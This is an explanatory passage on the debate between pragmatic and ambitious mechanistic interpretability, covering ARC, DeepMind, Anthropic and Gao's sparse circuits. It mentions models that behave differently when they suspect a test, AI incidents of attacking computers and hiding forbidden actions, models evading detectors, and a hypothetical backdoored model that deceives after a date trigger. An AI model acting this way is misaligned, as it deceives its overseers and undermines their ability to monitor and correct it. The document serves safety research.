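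This result doesn't show that large models are proportionally harder to read. A network with sixteen neurons may have to use the same neurons for many jobs, and Cammarata found neurons with more specific roles in larger image models. ARC replies that language models can easily do these small tasks, so anyone who hopes to understand a language model completely should first be able to explain the small networks. That seems right for complete understanding, but the argument is weaker when the goal is to explain a single behaviour.

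In October 2026, Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, responded to Cammarata's essay on neurons. He wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). The article, which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, doesn't define what the percentage measures. It could be a share of parameters, behaviour or surprise, and each would give a different figure, so Hilton's number is better read as an expert's judgement than as a measurement. Cammarata's 90% is the share of neuron poles that have one main job. Both numbers could be right, because a label such as "Colorado" gives little information about what the model will do with the neuron's output.

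### Two teams change course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up full reverse-engineering as its main aim during 2025. Its leader, Neel Nanda, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that September that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. In December the team set out its alternative in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team wants researchers to work directly on problems that matter for a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI), to choose those where they have a comparative advantage, and to measure progress on proxy tasks. A proxy task is a measurable stand-in for the real goal, such as detecting harmful requests in wordings absent from the detector's training data. The team's disappointing results with SAEs on that task contributed to this view, but the team also claims more broadly that a partial understanding can have a large effect.

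Nanda opened a talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in safety tests but often said it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers steered the model away from this suspicion to see whether the good behaviour would last, and in some tests the model misbehaved more often. To do this, they needed a direction that worked for steering, but they didn't need to know how the model forms the suspicion.

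A year later, on 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had long aimed to decompose models into interpretable components and describe how these produce behaviour. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Two of its main aims are to monitor misalignment that models don't put into words and to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

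One of Lindsey's reasons is that a model's written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to its thinking. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, developers will need methods that read activations, such as the lenses and verbalizers, to find what the text leaves out. Another reason is the growing number of incidents, including attacks by AI systems on real computers and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was thinking when it acted and what in its context led to the decision.

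How much of a model needs to be explained depends on the aim, and neither monitoring nor root-cause investigation requires an account of the whole model. Monitoring requires a reliable detector, but perhaps no explanation of the underlying mechanism. A root-cause investigation requires an explanation of one behaviour, including how training produced it.

Nanda and Lindsey were among the 29 or so researchers who wrote the 2025 review of open problems (Sharkey et al.), and what it proposes is close to what their teams now do. Sharkey and colleagues also want better monitoring, control and prediction of AI systems, but they put more emphasis on improving the methods, with better ways to split networks into parts, describe the parts and validate the descriptions. The two teams now start with a practical problem and improve a method when the problem requires it. They find out sooner when a method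 is useless, but they have less reason to work on questions such as what makes a dictionary the right one, since a detector can pass its proxy task whichever dictionary it came from.

### The case for understanding everything

Days after the DeepMind team announced its change, Leo Gao defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI's team. He argues partly by analogy with debugging. A programmer can study a faulty program by making it print messages, but each message gives little information, and together they may mislead. A debugger shows the program's full state and often exposes several wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects a mechanistic account of a model to help in the same way when the model's behaviour fits several hypotheses, for example that it is honest or that it is scheming.

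Gao also argues that AGI will probably look very different from current models. Someone who fixes a program by trying settings until it works can't predict when the fix will fail. Knowing why it works would give them a better chance. He thinks many pragmatic methods will definitely break at some point, and that their users are hoping they last long enough.

Gao argues that progress toward the ambitious goal can be measured. One test replaces a model's activations with those a written explanation predicts. Another, causal scrubbing, replaces each activation with one from a different input that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is complete, the model should perform as well as before. Gao reports that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so researchers use weaker tests and make them stricter over time.

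Gao's example of progress is circuit sparsity, in which he and his colleagues train new models with few connections. The 2022 circuit for indirect objects has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels. In the sparse models, half a dozen channels and neurons explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity. The sparse models' circuits also pass a slightly harder test, because the researchers set everything outside them to its average over all the training text, rather than over sentences from the task. But the models were built to be readable, and Gao concedes that randomly chosen neurons in them are much less clear than those in the chosen circuits. He hopes to build an interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1 and use what he learns to build an interpretable GPT-2.

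A reader's comment on the essay raises a harder objection, that no person can hold all the detail in a large model, and that answering even one question with certainty is no easier, since the person would have to show that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model overturns the answer. Self-repair makes this a practical worry, because backup heads can overturn a conclusion drawn from the main ones. The commenter adds that if the ambitious side settles for answers that are merely more robust than today's, it is hard to distinguish from the pragmatic side. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* rejects the goal altogether, arguing that complex systems can't easily be reduced to simple mechanisms. ARC's trouble with a 432-parameter model supports that view, but Gao's sparse circuits suggest that the difficulty depends partly on the training method.

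### Whether partial knowledge carries over

Much of the dispute depends on how well partial tools keep working when the model changes, and the evidence so far is mixed. DeepMind's linear probe kept working on new jailbreaks even though nobody had traced the mechanism behind it, but the model had not changed. When DeepSeek replaced the single residual stream with several, the plain sum behind direct logit attribution no longer held. Researchers could still adapt the R-lens to the new design because they knew which quantities to hold constant. To do this, they had to understand the architecture's arithmetic, but not the algorithms the model had learned.

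Developers who use a detector's results to correct a model may also teach it to evade the detector instead of stopping the behaviour. Another commenter on Gao's essay argues that this limits every method that finds a signal and optimises against it. A full account might let developers correct the cause of the problem, and might be harder for a model to evade. There is little evidence yet that a full account would have these advantages, since nobody has one to test.

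*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post by yogesh, complains that proxy tasks mix up two goals, and that researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving the metric. The complaint is fair if the proxy always uses today's models. It would be much less convincing if researchers kept their method for building a detector fixed and applied it to several later generations of models with different architectures and training. They could test both detectors chosen by score alone and detectors whose mechanism someone had traced. If both kinds kept working equally well, Gao's case for the extra effort of tracing mechanisms would be much weaker. If the first kind failed without warning, while people who knew the mechanism correctly predicted when the second kind would fail, the pragmatic teams would have a practical reason to do more reverse-engineering.

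### Showing that something is absent

One clear example can prove that a model contains a bad mechanism, but proving that it contains none requires ruling out every place where one could be. Nanda is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, but in a passage quoted in *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026), he says that a failure to find it "tells us little". He doesn't expect any current line of research to give highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, but thinks the work would be justified if it helped with earlier systems.

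Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, suggested that looking inside models could help to set bounds on their possible errors. Testing alone sets weak bounds. If a model behaves well on a million randomly chosen inputs, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 3 in a million, which still allows 3,000 failures a day at a billion daily requests. The bound also holds only for inputs like those in the test. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032, so no random sample of today's requests would reveal the deception.

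Hilton's team has tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs in transformers with one to four layers. Extrapolating from the model's activations worked better than plain sampling, but searching for inputs likely to cause the output worked better still. Partial access to the internals therefore already helps in models this small, but the best results so far have come from directed search rather than from an explanation of the model.

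ARC is betting that better explanations will eventually be possible. In *returning to arc*, its executive director, Paul Christiano, describes a plan to find mechanistic explanations of a network's behaviour and use them to detect and correct misalignment. ARC wants algorithms to produce these explanations, and people might never read them. It describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'". Relying on algorithms would avoid the objection that no person can hold a whole model in mind, but people would have to trust the algorithms.

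To persuade people who share Nanda's view, ARC would need a method that certifies safe models but not near-identical ones with a rare trigger that ordinary tests never set off. The method would have to work on models with far more than 432 parameters, and against triggers designed by people who know how it works. If such methods kept failing even on modest networks, developers would have to treat interpretability as a way to find problems and rely on other safeguards for those it misses.

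### Whether automation changes the cost

Cammarata is optimistic partly because AI agents can run huge numbers of experiments on neurons. Labelling neurons is easy to divide among agents. Llama 3.1 8B has about 450,000 neurons, so labelling them all at one cent each would cost $4,500. But it has about 100 billion pairs of neurons, and examining every pair at the same price would cost a billion dollars. Larger combinations would be too numerous to examine at any price. Cheap labour therefore makes it affordable to label every neuron, but a complete account of how neurons interact still requires a way to safely ignore most of the combinations.

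Automation also affects the choice between short and long projects. The commenter who worried about optimising against detectors wants the field to judge an ambitious agenda by where it could lead after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labour. If agents could do that work in one year, the agenda would fit within the 6 to 18 months that Lindsey gives as Anthropic's horizon. But agents would have to speed up interpretability research before they made new models too different from the ones being studied.

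Agents make the fastest progress on tasks that a computer can score, but interpretability has few scores that nobody can game. One is ARC's challenge on the 432-parameter model, where a solution must estimate the model's accuracy from its weights at least as precisely as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. Precision is averaged over many altered copies of the model, so a lucky guess won't pass. If agents solved the challenge and their method then worked on networks ten and a hundred times larger, the argument that full understanding would take too much work would weaken considerably. More labour alone would not be enough if they found a separate trick for each network and the tricks grew longer with the network's size.
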